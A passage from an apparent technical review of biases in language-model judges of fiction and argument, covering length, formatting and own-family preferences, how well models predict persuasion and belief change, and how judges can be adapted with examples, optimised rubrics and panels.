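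Removing a judge's preference for length can also make the judge less accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes earlier work in which two such corrections lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. A longer story may have a better developed plot, so it is better to match the judge's preference for length to that of readers than to remove it.

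Formatting had a larger effect than length on most of Soumik's judges. Given the same content in plain prose and in markdown (headings, bold type and bullet points), the two Gemini models and Claude scored between +0.68 and +0.76 in favour of markdown, Llama +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. With so few pairs, the people's 57% may be due to chance. The texts were chat answers, and most fiction has no bullet points, but a story with a bold title or section headings could gain an advantage unrelated to the writing. Stripping the markup from both texts before judging removes that advantage.

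### A model's own relatives

It is harder to test whether a judge favours writing by its own family of models. A Qwen judge may prefer Qwen's answers because it is biased or because the answers are better.

Awuni and colleagues worked around this by having four families of open models judge one another's answers to 194 prompts. No judge saw answers that it had written itself. Write *P*(*j*, *c*) for the average support that judge *j* gives to answers from family *c*. The obvious test compares how a judge treats its own family and how it treats the others. By that measure Qwen looked strongly biased (+0.160) and Yi looked neutral (−0.004), mostly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. The researchers instead kept the writer fixed and changed the judge:

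$$\text{lift}_f = P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f)$$

Each judge gave its own model family's answers more support than the other judges did. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three. Yi's got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, the same gap of about 7.6 points. The gap was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. On a subset of pairs that two human annotators had labelled, the effect did not shrink after accounting for their verdicts.

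These lifts are small compared with some of the order and formatting effects, but they can decide a close contest. When one judge in a panel of four belonged to the same family as one of the writers, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel.

Judges may prefer answers from their own model family partly because they can predict that text more easily. On average, judges gave each token (a word or piece of a word) about twice the probability in same-family answers as in others. When the researchers added this difference to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. They don't claim that predictability causes the preference, since good writing might also be easier to predict. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes a similar earlier finding by Wataoka and colleagues, that judges' preference for their own writing may be a more general preference for predictable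 text.

Not every judge favours its own output or that of its model family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges compared feedback on stories, not the stories themselves. Gemma and Llama favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points relative to the other judges, while Qwen marked its own family down by 2.8. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two weaker Claude models barely did, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than they deserved.

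### Familiar wording in human labels

The preference for predictable text may come partly from people. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that human raters favour familiar wording, which they call typicality bias. They cite psychological findings that people tend to like what they have met before and to trust text that is easy to read.

To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer for correctness and for overall helpfulness. Both answers in a pair had the same correctness rating. As a measure of familiarity, the researchers used the average log-probability per token that a base model gave the answer, since a base model has learned what text usually looks like. They then modelled the reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as

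$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where *r*_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref is the base model and ε is noise. If α is above zero, raters reward familiar wording beyond what the answer's usefulness deserves. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. In practice, an answer's chance of winning rose from about 41% to 59% as it went from one standard deviation less familiar than its rival to one standard deviation more familiar.

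The effect is clear, but familiar wording may not be the only cause. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness. The regression also didn't control for length, and longer answers tend to have higher average probabilities because later words are easier for a model to predict.

Zhang and colleagues also tested four other preference datasets with five smaller base models, which assigned higher probability to the preferred text in 52% to 62% of pairs. This evidence is weaker because they could not match the answers for correctness and GPT-4 had labelled one of the datasets. None of the tests focused on fiction. Still, if several stories are equally good, even a mild preference for familiar wording could decide which one is chosen, and the writing of a model trained on such labels could become less varied.

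### Does training pass the preference on to judges?

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* tested whether post-training makes a judge prefer predictable stories. It examined two open families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released a version from each stage of training. Both families start with a base model, which then goes through imitation training and DPO. OLMo-2 adds a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

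Each of the seven versions wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made. Each version also judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Base models can't follow instructions reliably, so the researchers ended the prompt with "The more creative response is Response" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to "A" and "B" as the next token, rather than asking for a written verdict. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They also ran the test with "better" in place of "creative".

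The measure of predictability is a surprise score, the average negative log-probability that a reader model gives to a story's tokens:

$$s = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.05 adds 3.0. Lower scores mean more predictable stories. The opening words of a story are hard to guess without the prompt, so leaving it out makes short texts look original. Before the researchers included the prompt, a story consisting only of the word "Silence" scored 6.2, about three times the average for base-model stories.

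Post-training made the writing more predictable. As measured by the other family's base model, stories from OLMo-2's trained versions were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than stories from its base model. For Zephyr, the drop was 24% to 25%. Nearly all of the drop came from training the models to imitate example answers, before any preference training.

For the judges, the researchers fitted a regression to each version's choices:

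$$p_x = a + b\,(s_x - s_y) + c\,(\ln L_x - \ln L_y)$$

Here *p*ₓ is the probability that the judge picks story *x* over story *y*, *s* is the surprise score and *L* is length. A negative *b* means the judge favours the more predictable story when length is held fixed, and a positive *c* means it favours the longer one. The table gives some of these slopes and the results of a check in which each judge compared 60 stories with copies whose word order had been scrambled.

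| Judge | Surprise slope *b* ("better") | Length slope *c* ("creative") | Chose intact story ("better") | Chose intact story ("creative") |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2 base | −0.057 | +0.005 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 imitation | −0.048 | +0.078 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | −0.064 | +0.102 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | −0.069 | +0.108 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | +0.024 | +0.121 | 97% | 88% |
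| Zephyr imitation | +0.023 | +0.131 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | +0.076 | +0.202 | 98% | 40% |

The estimated effect of surprise on the judges' choices hardly changed between the base and final models. For OLMo-2, the stories in an average pair differed by 0.40 in surprise, which gave the more predictable story an estimated advantage of about 2.3 percentage points with the base judge and 2.8 with the final judge. Zephyr's estimates slightly favoured the less predictable story. With only ten prompts, the study could have missed a modest change. Its 95% upper bound on the increase in preference for the more predictable story was 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 for the pairs that differed most.

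Training did strengthen other biases. When judges were asked which story was more creative, doubling a story's length raised its chance of winning by almost nothing with OLMo-2's base judge and by about 7 percentage points with its final one. With Zephyr, the increase grew from about 8 points to 14. When judges were asked which story was better, training again made Zephyr favour longer stories more, but it shifted OLMo-2 towards shorter ones. Training also made display order matter more. For the creativity question, the average gap between a judge's probabilities in the two display orders rose from 0.15 to 0.37 for OLMo-2 and from 0.15 to 0.21 for Zephyr.

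The study can't show whether predictability itself affects any of these judges' preferences, because the two stories in each pair came from different training stages. A judge that seems to prefer less predictable stories might instead prefer those from a particular stage. When the researchers controlled for stage on the longer stories, some of OLMo-2's slopes changed sign.

They then used one version of Zephyr to try to build cleaner pairs of stories that differed only in predictability. Making the model choose words more randomly produced less predictable stories, but some no longer made sense. In one, a map shows a river, and the next line explains that the river hasn't existed for centuries. The two researchers rated eight pairs without knowing how they had produced each story, and preferred the more predictable story in six. A judge that prefers the more predictable stories might simply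 be recognising better writing.

### Scrambled stories

The scrambled copies, which were stories with their words in random order, were meant to be an easy check. Every judge passed when asked which text was better, but no trained judge passed when asked which was more creative. OLMo-2's trained versions mostly answered "A" whichever text came first, which put their accuracy near 50%. Zephyr's imitation-trained version picked the scrambled text 87% of the time. The researchers suggest that it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual".

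A grammatical error in the prompt, which asked for the "more better" response, doesn't explain the difference. Two of the judges were retested with correct grammar and chose the intact story 95% and 97% of the time. Changing the prompt to each model's usual chat format didn't fix the poor results for "creative".

These models are small, and real submissions don't have shuffled words. On the real pairs, the same judges gave varied and sometimes sensible answers. Still, the result shows how much can depend on one word in the prompt, and the check is easy to repeat with a larger judge. Passing it is only a minimum requirement, because even when asked which story was better, no judge reliably detected that a story had been written for a different prompt, with accuracy between 50% and 70%.

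### Human and machine authors

All the stories in that experiment came from models, but Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) compared human and model stories in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*. They took 100 human stories from r/WritingPrompts and had five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 20 each in response to other prompts from the forum. A group of 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without knowing who had written them. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the same qualities, one at a time.

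| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

People's ratings of the human and AI stories differed significantly on only two of the 11 qualities, authenticity and elaboration, favouring the AI stories on both. The judge, Llama, rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11. Llama wrote none of the stories, so what Tutone and colleagues call self-preference looks more like a preference for machine prose in general. Other model judges have also shown this preference when comparing machine-written sections of research papers with sections by experts.

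The creativity scores are weaker evidence of bias in the judge than they first appear. The gap between the AI and human stories was almost the same in people's scores (0.11 points) as in the judge's (0.10). The judge's gap is statistically significant because its scores barely vary. It gave every AI story 5.00 for creativity, and the human stories averaged 4.90, as they would if ten of the 100 scored 4 and the rest scored 5. The judge may have a larger preference than this gap shows, since it could not score the AI stories above 5. Scores for qualities such as novelty are stronger evidence of bias, because the judge's gap there was 0.70 and people's was 0.15.

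On the human-written stories, the judge's scores correlated weakly with people's for creativity (Kendall's τ = 0.23) and hardly at all for surprise (τ = 0.01). Each story had about 2.2 human ratings on average, so even a very good judge could not have matched them closely. Most raters were native Italian speakers, and they could read the stories in English or Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human-written stories, which may have made them read more like AI prose and narrowed the gap in people's ratings. The experiment used a single judge, which is older than the models that wrote the AI stories. The results don't show how strongly a current model would favour AI writing, or whether the same judge would favour it when choosing between two stories.

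Judges can also favour one kind of machine prose over another more strongly than human readers do. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by models trained to reason before answering with stories by models without that training. Seven students of English or psychology voted on 60 pairs. The language-model judge combined several configurations of Llama and Qwen models, chosen for how well they had predicted people's ratings of older stories (a correlation of 0.64). It scored the reasoning model's story higher in 59 of the 60 pairs (98.3%), while the reasoning models received 55.2% of the students' votes.

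The first percentage counts pairs and the second counts individual votes, so the gap between them may overstate the disagreement. The DeepSeek pairs are stronger evidence, because the judge scored the story by the reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, higher in 19 of 20 pairs, while only 42.9% of the students' votes went to that model. The students' preference could be due to chance, since they agreed with one another only slightly more often than if they had voted at random, but their votes don't support the judge's consistent preference for DeepSeek-R1.

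Style may explain part of it. The judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. Sentence length can't explain the DeepSeek result, because the two DeepSeek models wrote sentences of similar length.

### How the findings fit together

Tutone and colleagues measured what one fully trained judge preferred, while *Is the Judge Its Twin?* measured how much training changed small judges' preferences. A judge's strong preference for AI stories could come entirely from pretraining or from imitating example answers. Neither study can show whether preference training adds to it, because Tutone and colleagues had no base version of their judge and *Is the Judge Its Twin?* had no human stories.

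Sounding like AI prose also differs from being predictable to a model. In the study of psychological depth, the judge preferred the reasoning models' stories even though they were less predictable to Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models behind the judge. In the experiment by Tutone and colleagues, both people and the judge tended to give lower scores to less predictable human stories, but the judge's scores showed no such pattern among the AI stories. Correcting a judge for predictability would therefore probably leave much of its preference for AI prose in place.

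A judge won't necessarily learn the typicality bias in human labels, but the small-model study doesn't rule it out. By Zhang and colleagues' estimates, a gap of 0.4 in average log-probability would give the more familiar of two equally useful answers about a 56% chance of winning. OLMo-2's base judge already favored predictable stories by 2 to 3 points. The upper bound on the effect of training is large enough to roughly double that advantage, which would also bring the judge close to 56%. Zephyr's estimates show no sign of such an increase. The comparison between the studies is rough because one used chat answers and the other used very short stories.

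### Checks before trusting a judge

Most of these biases vary between judges, sometimes even in direction, so published figures are a poor substitute for testing the judge, prompt and kind of text that will be used. A few hundred human-labeled pairs are enough for an initial test.

1. Run every pair in both orders and count the reversals. A rate above 50% means that the judge is following position.
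2. Pair some stories with scrambled copies of themselves, using the exact wording of the real prompt. If the judge doesn't nearly always choose the intact story, change the wording or the judge.
3. Work out how often the longer text wins, for the judge and for readers, and compare the two rates.
4. Give the judge the same text with and without markup. If the verdicts favour one version, strip the markup from everything.
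5. Report agreement separately for pairs by two people, pairs by two models and mixed pairs. On the mixed pairs, compare how often the judge and the readers choose the AI text. Hide the source from readers, since Morabito and colleagues found that a model's description affects people's ratings of it.
6. Repeat the test with a judge from a different family, especially if a relative of the first judge wrote some of the texts.
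7. If the judge gives scores, count how many texts get the top one. A judge that gives half the stories full marks can't rank that half, and a forced choice between pairs may work better.

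## Predicting whether an argument will persuade

Suppose a campaign group has two leaflets in favour of a new tram line and asks a judge which is more persuasive. The group could mean the leaflet that seems more convincing to a reader, the one an observer would expect to convince local residents, or the one that leaves residents more in favour of the tram. The first two are opinions about a text, while the third is belief change, an effect on the reader that the group could measure with an experiment.

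Preference data bears most directly on whether readers think an argument is well made. A rater who picks one of two answers is giving an opinion of the text, and usually nobody asks what the rater believed about the subject beforehand or whether that belief changed. A model trained on such choices could learn to predict which arguments readers will consider well made and still be poor at predicting which ones will change their minds. For example, a resident may admire a leaflet's case for a new tram and still oppose the tram, or may change sides because a clumsy leaflet happens to mention the fare.

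### Ratings and effects

Campaign designers have long tested messages by asking people how persuasive they find them. Across 151 pairs of messages with measurements of both ratings and effects, the higher-rated message was more effective only 58% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

Ratings can look more useful for predicting persuasion than they are, because the people who like an argument tend to be the ones it moves. Suppose three people read leaflet A, rate it 3, 5 and 7, and move 0, 1 and 2 points towards its position. Three others read leaflet B, rate it 2, 4 and 6, and move 1, 2 and 3 points. Across the six readers, ratings and movement correlate at 0.66. But B has the larger average effect (2 points against 1) despite its lower average rating (4 against 5), so a judge that predicted every rating perfectly would pick the less persuasive leaflet. Choosing between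 texts requires knowing whether a text's average score predicts its average effect.

The two measures sometimes agree. In one experiment in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people gave higher ratings to AI-written political messages that matched their ideology, and were also willing to donate more to the politicians who used them. But willingness to donate is not belief change, and the pattern was less consistent in the paper's other experiments. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) describes the personalization paper's effects on what people would pay or donate as smaller and less reliable than its effects on ratings. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* cites earlier findings that people can think better of a message without changing their attitude.

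Studies of persuasiveness don't all measure the same thing, so their headline results should be read with care. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined seven studies whose outcomes ranged from attitude change to perceived effectiveness. It warns that perceived effectiveness may overestimate persuasive success, and it used those ratings only when a study had no more direct measure.

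### Replies that changed someone's mind

On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to challenge it. When a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster marks it with a delta (Δ), which gives researchers labels for belief change without an experiment. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used these marks to test eight models, including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3 and the older GPT-4o-mini. They found 2,262 posts with at least one reply that had earned a delta without further discussion. They paired each successful reply with a randomly chosen unsuccessful reply to the same post, which gave 3,016 pairs. The models read the post and one reply at a time. In the main condition, the prompt told the model to play the original poster and decide whether the reply had changed its view.

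Cohen's kappa between the models and the posters ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Because exactly half the replies had earned a delta, a model that ignored the text would be right half the time, however often it predicted a delta. These kappas therefore mean that GPT-5.5 was right about 59% of the time (0.5 + 0.178/2) and GPT-4o-mini about 54%. With 6,032 replies, the margin of error is a little over 1 percentage point, so both models did better than chance, but not by much.

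Models with similar accuracy made very different mistakes. GLM-4.7 rejected 62% of the replies that had worked and accepted 27% of those that hadn't. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 84% of the successful replies, but 75% of the unsuccessful ones. Chen and colleagues didn't have the models choose between the two replies in a pair, which would have cancelled out a general tendency to accept or reject. The results are therefore not directly comparable with the pair accuracies for stories.

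To see which cues mattered, the researchers fitted one regression to the posters' decisions and another to the models'. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the feature was associated with success, and a ratio below 1 means it was associated with failure.

| Feature | People | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links in the reply | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Reply has few words in common with the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
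| Assertive words in the reply ("certainly", "nothing") | 1.07 | 1.01* |
| "We" and "our" in the reply | 1.03* | 0.90 |
| "I" and "my" in the original post | 0.99* | 1.16 |
| Bullet points or numbered lists in the reply | 1.06* | 1.05 |

*Not statistically significant.

Both people and models favoured long replies with links. They differed most clearly over new content. People were more likely to change their minds when a reply went beyond the words of their post, while models favoured replies that stayed close to it. Assertive language helped persuade people but had no reliable effect on models. The paper also reports that models favour formatting, but its estimates for people and models are almost identical. The models' estimate probably reached significance because eight models supplied eight times as many judgements.

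GPT-5.1 also labelled each reply for appeals to reason, emotion and credibility. Replies that relied on emotion alone worked on people 42% of the time and on models 24% of the time. There were only about 60 such replies (1% of the total), so the human figure has a margin of error of about 12 points. Models seemed to give more weight than people to signs of credibility, such as professional experience or a respected source. The roughly 900 replies that combined all three appeals worked on people 57% of the time and on models 66% of the time. Whether the original post made a claim about facts, values or policy had no measurable effect on agreement.

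The models agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with the posters. Kappa between two models ranged from 0.190 to 0.548. Chen and colleagues see this as a sign that the models share a way of judging arguments. Some of the gap is expected, because a poster's reaction also depends on things no model could see, such as what the poster already knew. Still, models that make the same mistakes can't correct one another in a vote. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) similarly concludes that polling many models is no substitute for surveying real people.

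The labels are also noisy. A reply without a delta may have gone unread, or may have won the poster over later in the conversation. A delta can mean anything from a partial concession to a complete reversal. This noise lowers the best score any judge could reach, and nobody knows by how much.

### Whether people would do better

A score of 59% would be easier to interpret with a human score for comparison. Chen and colleagues ran a second condition in which models had to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers. All eight judged fewer replies persuasive than in the first condition. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 76% of the successful replies, up from 16%, and its answers in the two conditions matched on only 41% of replies. The study shows that models are poor at predicting one person's change of mind. But no outside person read the same posts and guessed which replies had earned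 a delta, so people may be just as poor at it.

*Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an older study, does include human scores. It used debates from debate.org, a site that has since closed, where voters recorded which side had made the more convincing arguments and which side they agreed with before and after the debate. On 833 political debates, GPT-4 named the side that voters had found more convincing 60.50% of the time, while a single voter matched the others 60.69% of the time. Guessing among the three possible answers ("Pro", "Con" and "Tie") would have been right 33.3% of the time. The paper is inconsistent about whether a voter's own vote counted towards the majority. If it did, the human score is slightly inflated, and GPT-4 may have done better than a typical voter.

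This was a good result for a model of its time, but it concerns opinions of the arguments, which are the target closest to preference data. GPT-5-mini's 72% agreement with the majority of readers on arguments about single-use plastics also concerns opinions. Neither result conflicts with the low scores on ChangeMyView, where the label is whether someone's view changed.

Rescala and colleagues also asked models and paid crowdworkers to predict which side a voter would agree with after a debate, given a description of the voter. On 751 votes about abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment, GPT-4 was right 44.38% of the time and the crowdworkers 39.86%. The crowdworkers were only a little better than chance, which makes the 59% on ChangeMyView weaker evidence of a problem specific to models.

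But a model can predict a voter's position after a debate without predicting whether the debate changed it. For example, it can correctly predict that a religious voter will oppose abortion from the voter's description alone. Given only such descriptions, GPT-4 correctly predicted voters' positions before the debate 42.82% of the time. Reading the arguments seems to have added little, if anything, to its accuracy. The site's records would allow a direct test on the voters who changed sides, but these tasks didn't isolate them.

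### Automated scores and simulated readers

An automated measure of belief change would be useful to developers because experiments with people are slow and expensive, and training is already making models more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that post-training raised measured persuasiveness by as much as 51%.

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tried to automate such a measure in 2024. For each argument of about 250 words, three people rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read the argument and rated their support again. When the researchers used models in place of people in a similar procedure, the models' scores "did not correlate well with human judgments". The researchers suggested that the models might favour their own arguments, be swayed too easily by any argument or lack the social understanding that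 the task requires. They didn't report the size of the correlation or test which explanation was right.

The human data may be part of what makes persuasion hard to predict. *Can we predict persuasiveness better than Anthropic?*, a LessWrong post, reanalysed Anthropic's published results. It found that when people read the same argument and started with the same level of support, the changes in their support correlated only weakly. Predictions by GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o correlated with the actual changes almost as strongly, although all three models overestimated how much people's support would change.

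With so few readers, even a very good judge would have looked mediocre. If two readers' shifts correlate at 0.1, a judge's correlation with the average shift can be at most 0.5 with three readers and 0.92 with 50.

Another approach is to simulate an audience by prompting a model to answer as many different people would, then averaging the answers. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues did this with GPT-4 for 70 survey experiments in the United States. The simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. In the final version of the study, the correlation was still strong, but the simulations systematically overestimated the size of the effects.

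That result can be consistent with a kappa of 0.178 because the tasks are very different. Hewitt and colleagues predicted average effects on large groups, so differences between individual readers averaged out. Their experiments also covered many topics and treatments, some presumably much stronger than others. Two leaflets for the same tram line are likely to differ far less, so a model that can tell a strong treatment from a useless one may still be unable to rank the leaflets.

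Simulations have done worse in some direct comparisons. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) compared about 1,200 Americans with models playing those same people and models playing invented characters. All three groups read a statement or talked to a chatbot that encouraged greener behaviour. After one version of the chat, support for climate policies rose by about 1.4 points out of 100 among the real people, 5.0 among their simulated counterparts and 10.1 among the invented characters.

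An exaggerated effect would matter less if the simulation still ranked the strategies correctly, but it may not have. Across the four persuasion strategies, the correlation between the invented characters' final support for climate policies and real people's was −0.91. With only four strategies, this could easily be chance, but it gives no support to screening messages on simulated readers first. The researchers had done this themselves, using 15,000 simulated conversations to choose the strategies.

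Other tests against real behaviour have had similar results. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) describes earlier findings that simulated readers overstate the effect of rewriting a headline and that simulated customers express half as much resistance as real people who didn't buy. The paper also scores models against clicks in randomised headline experiments. Clicks measure actual behaviour rather than stated intentions, but they indicate interest and don't show that anyone's beliefs changed.

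In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) looked at why simulated readers go wrong. They had GPT-5 argue with people, who reported their belief in a claim after each of its messages. They then built three simulated readers. The first was a model prompted to play a person, and the second's prompt also described how the relevant beliefs were connected. The third kept its beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of linked statements with a probability for each. A language model picked out the points in each message, and a fixed rule updated the probabilities.

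In one test, the persuader only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. On a scale from 0 to 1, the plain model moved 0.076 more in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments, and the model with the extra description moved 0.098 more. The network moved 0.069 less. In one conversation about internet censorship, the plain model moved 0.89 after the repetition and 0.003 after real arguments.

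The choice of simulated reader also changed which persuader seemed best. Moore and colleagues ranked five leading models alongside the repeated sentence, which came second with the plain model, first with the model that had the extra description and last with the network. A campaign group that tested its leaflets on a plain model could therefore choose a repeated slogan over an argument.

Preference training may contribute to this weakness. Chen and colleagues cite research that traces models' tendency to agree with the user to training on human preferences, and a model playing a reader receives the argument as a user's message. This would fit with models being harder to convince as observers. But the tendency to agree can't explain all of the weakness, because GLM-4.7 and two other models were more likely to reject a good argument than to accept a bad one even when they played the poster.

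The Bayesian network is promising, but its ranking of persuaders has not been checked against people, because no human participant faced most of the persuaders, including the repeated sentence. GPT-5.4 rated the network's conversations as about as human-like as real ones, but that rating also comes from a model. In a direct comparison with people who started from similar beliefs, the average error was 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for each of the other two simulated readers. This comparison used only 76 people and one claim, so it can't show which of the three is most accurate.

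### How to validate a persuasion judge

To find out whether a judge can predict belief change, researchers need to measure each reader's position before and after reading. They also need a group that reads a control text on an unrelated subject, because people may give a different answer the second time for reasons that have nothing to do with the argument. The effect of an argument is then

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{argument}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{control}}$$

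If support for the tram rises by 5 points among people who read the leaflet and by 2 points among people who read about gardening, the leaflet's effect is 3 points.

A control is useful only if people's reported opinions could change in it for reasons other than persuasion. Anthropic's control used arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and opinions hardly changed. But people are so sure of these facts that they might not report a change, even if they would do so on a less familiar issue to please the researchers. In Moore and colleagues' control condition, people rated a contested claim, then discussed something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats. Doudkin and colleagues' control group read a statement meant to persuade, so a comparison with that group measures only the chatbot's additional effect.

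The readers must come from the intended audience. People who post on ChangeMyView have asked others to challenge them, and may be easier to persuade than residents who find a leaflet on the doormat. Anthropic chose issues on which few people had firm views, so its results may not carry over to a bitter local dispute. Readers' starting positions matter too, because someone who already fully supports the tram can't become more supportive.

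Detecting small differences between arguments requires many readers. Noels and colleagues describe a large experiment in which a single message moved attitudes by about 6 points out of 100 compared with a control group, so two competent messages may differ by only 2 points. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 15 points, about 430 people would have to read each message to reduce the margin of error on the difference to 2 points. It is often more practical to test a judge on dozens of arguments with fewer readers each, then correlate its scores with the arguments' average effects. A follow-up some weeks later would show whether the effects last. Noels and colleagues found few studies with a follow-up, but several of those detected part of the original shift after a month or more.

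On ChangeMyView, both people and models favoured longer replies with links, so a judge could predict which arguments persuade with some accuracy by counting words. Researchers should therefore compare its predictions with those of a simple rule based on length, and with the guesses of outside readers who see the same arguments.

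## Adapting a judge to a particular standard of taste

A developer who has decided whose judgement to predict may find that an off-the-shelf judge predicts it badly. For example, the editors of a literary magazine might like stories with an unusual voice, while their judge keeps picking clearer, tidier ones. Changing the prompt takes the least work, because it needs few labels or none. Training a separate judge for each editor takes the most, because every editor has to label enough pairs for the judge to learn from. With any remedy, the developer should set aside some labelled pairs to test the result.

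### Examples and rubrics in the prompt

The quickest way to adapt a judge is to put a few labelled pairs in its prompt. When Chakrabarty and colleagues gave GPT-4o five examples, its average accuracy on their Writing Quality benchmark rose from 40.9% to 54.3%, and further examples didn't help. Nearly half of the gain came from pairs of human and AI passages, where accuracy rose from 7.5% to 39.5%, so GPT-4o still picked the AI passage most of the time. Accuracy rose from 47.7% to 67.3% on pairs of human passages but hardly changed on professional edits and crowd votes.

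A rubric may not help much, because model judges and people can interpret it differently. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026), experts scored about 300 AI-written product ideas on six qualities, using a rubric that described each score. Model judges given only this rubric agreed with the experts little better than chance on many of the qualities. The experts often disagreed with one another too. One description for innovativeness is "a use case I hadn't thought of", which depends on who is reading.

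### Rubrics fitted to expert writing

A developer can also have a model revise the rubric until it produces the desired verdicts. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this with published writing instead of ratings. The researchers removed a section, such as the introduction, from a high-quality academic paper and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. The judges preferred the model's section to the published one in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the judge.

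A standard rubric made the judging worse. When GPT-5.6 wrote the instructions for generating a rubric for each section, the model's section scored higher than the human author's every time. Early rubrics of this kind were mostly checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results, so a model that summarized the whole paper in every section met more criteria than a human author who had left things out on purpose.

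Li and colleagues therefore optimised the instructions for writing rubrics:

1. A model follows the current instructions to write a rubric for each missing section.
2. A judge uses the rubric to score the published section and the model's version.
3. Another model looks at the gap between the scores and at the cases where the published text lost, then revises the instructions to widen the gap in favour of the published text. The instructions have a length limit, so it can't simply keep adding criteria.
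4. After several rounds, the researchers keep the instructions that worked best.

The first test used 13 papers, eight for revising the rubrics and five for checking them. On those five, the published sections scored 4.2 points below the models' sections at the start and 2.8 points above them after the fifth round. Most of the change came from lower scores for the models' sections, whose average fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the average for the published sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0. Under the new rubrics, sections scored higher if they kept to their purpose and left out unneeded detail.

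The method needs no new ratings because it assumes that the human text is better. Each pair's label records only who wrote which section, so a rubric could succeed by detecting authorship. The researchers told the revising model to look for genuine quality instead of superficial signs, but nothing guarantees that it did.

One check suggests that the rubrics measured more than whether a human wrote the section. The published sections outscored GPT-5.6's by 0.37 points for papers with low-quality writing, 0.95 for medium and 1.39 for high. If the rubrics had only detected human authorship, the lead would have been about the same in all three groups. But even the sections from badly written papers scored higher than GPT-5.6's. GPT-5.6's sections may have been worse, or the rubrics may have given some credit for human authorship.

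For fiction, the assumption can be wrong. In the experiment with MFA writers, general readers preferred the prompted AI passages, and both groups preferred the fine-tuned ones. A rubric optimised on those pairs would have encoded the wrong preference. The magazine's editors could guard against this by reading some of the pairs blind before optimising the rubric, and by testing the finished rubric on pairs of human stories, where authorship doesn't reveal which one is preferred.

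A good rubric also needs a capable judge. Even with the optimised rubrics, Qwen3.5-27B scored a model's stories and Wikipedia sections above the human originals, while the stronger judges in the comparison favoured the originals.

### Panels of judges

A panel needs no labels either, only more computing. Several models judge each pair and the majority wins. If three judges are each right 65% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 72% of the time:

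$$0.65^3 + 3 \times 0.65^2 \times 0.35 = 0.72$$

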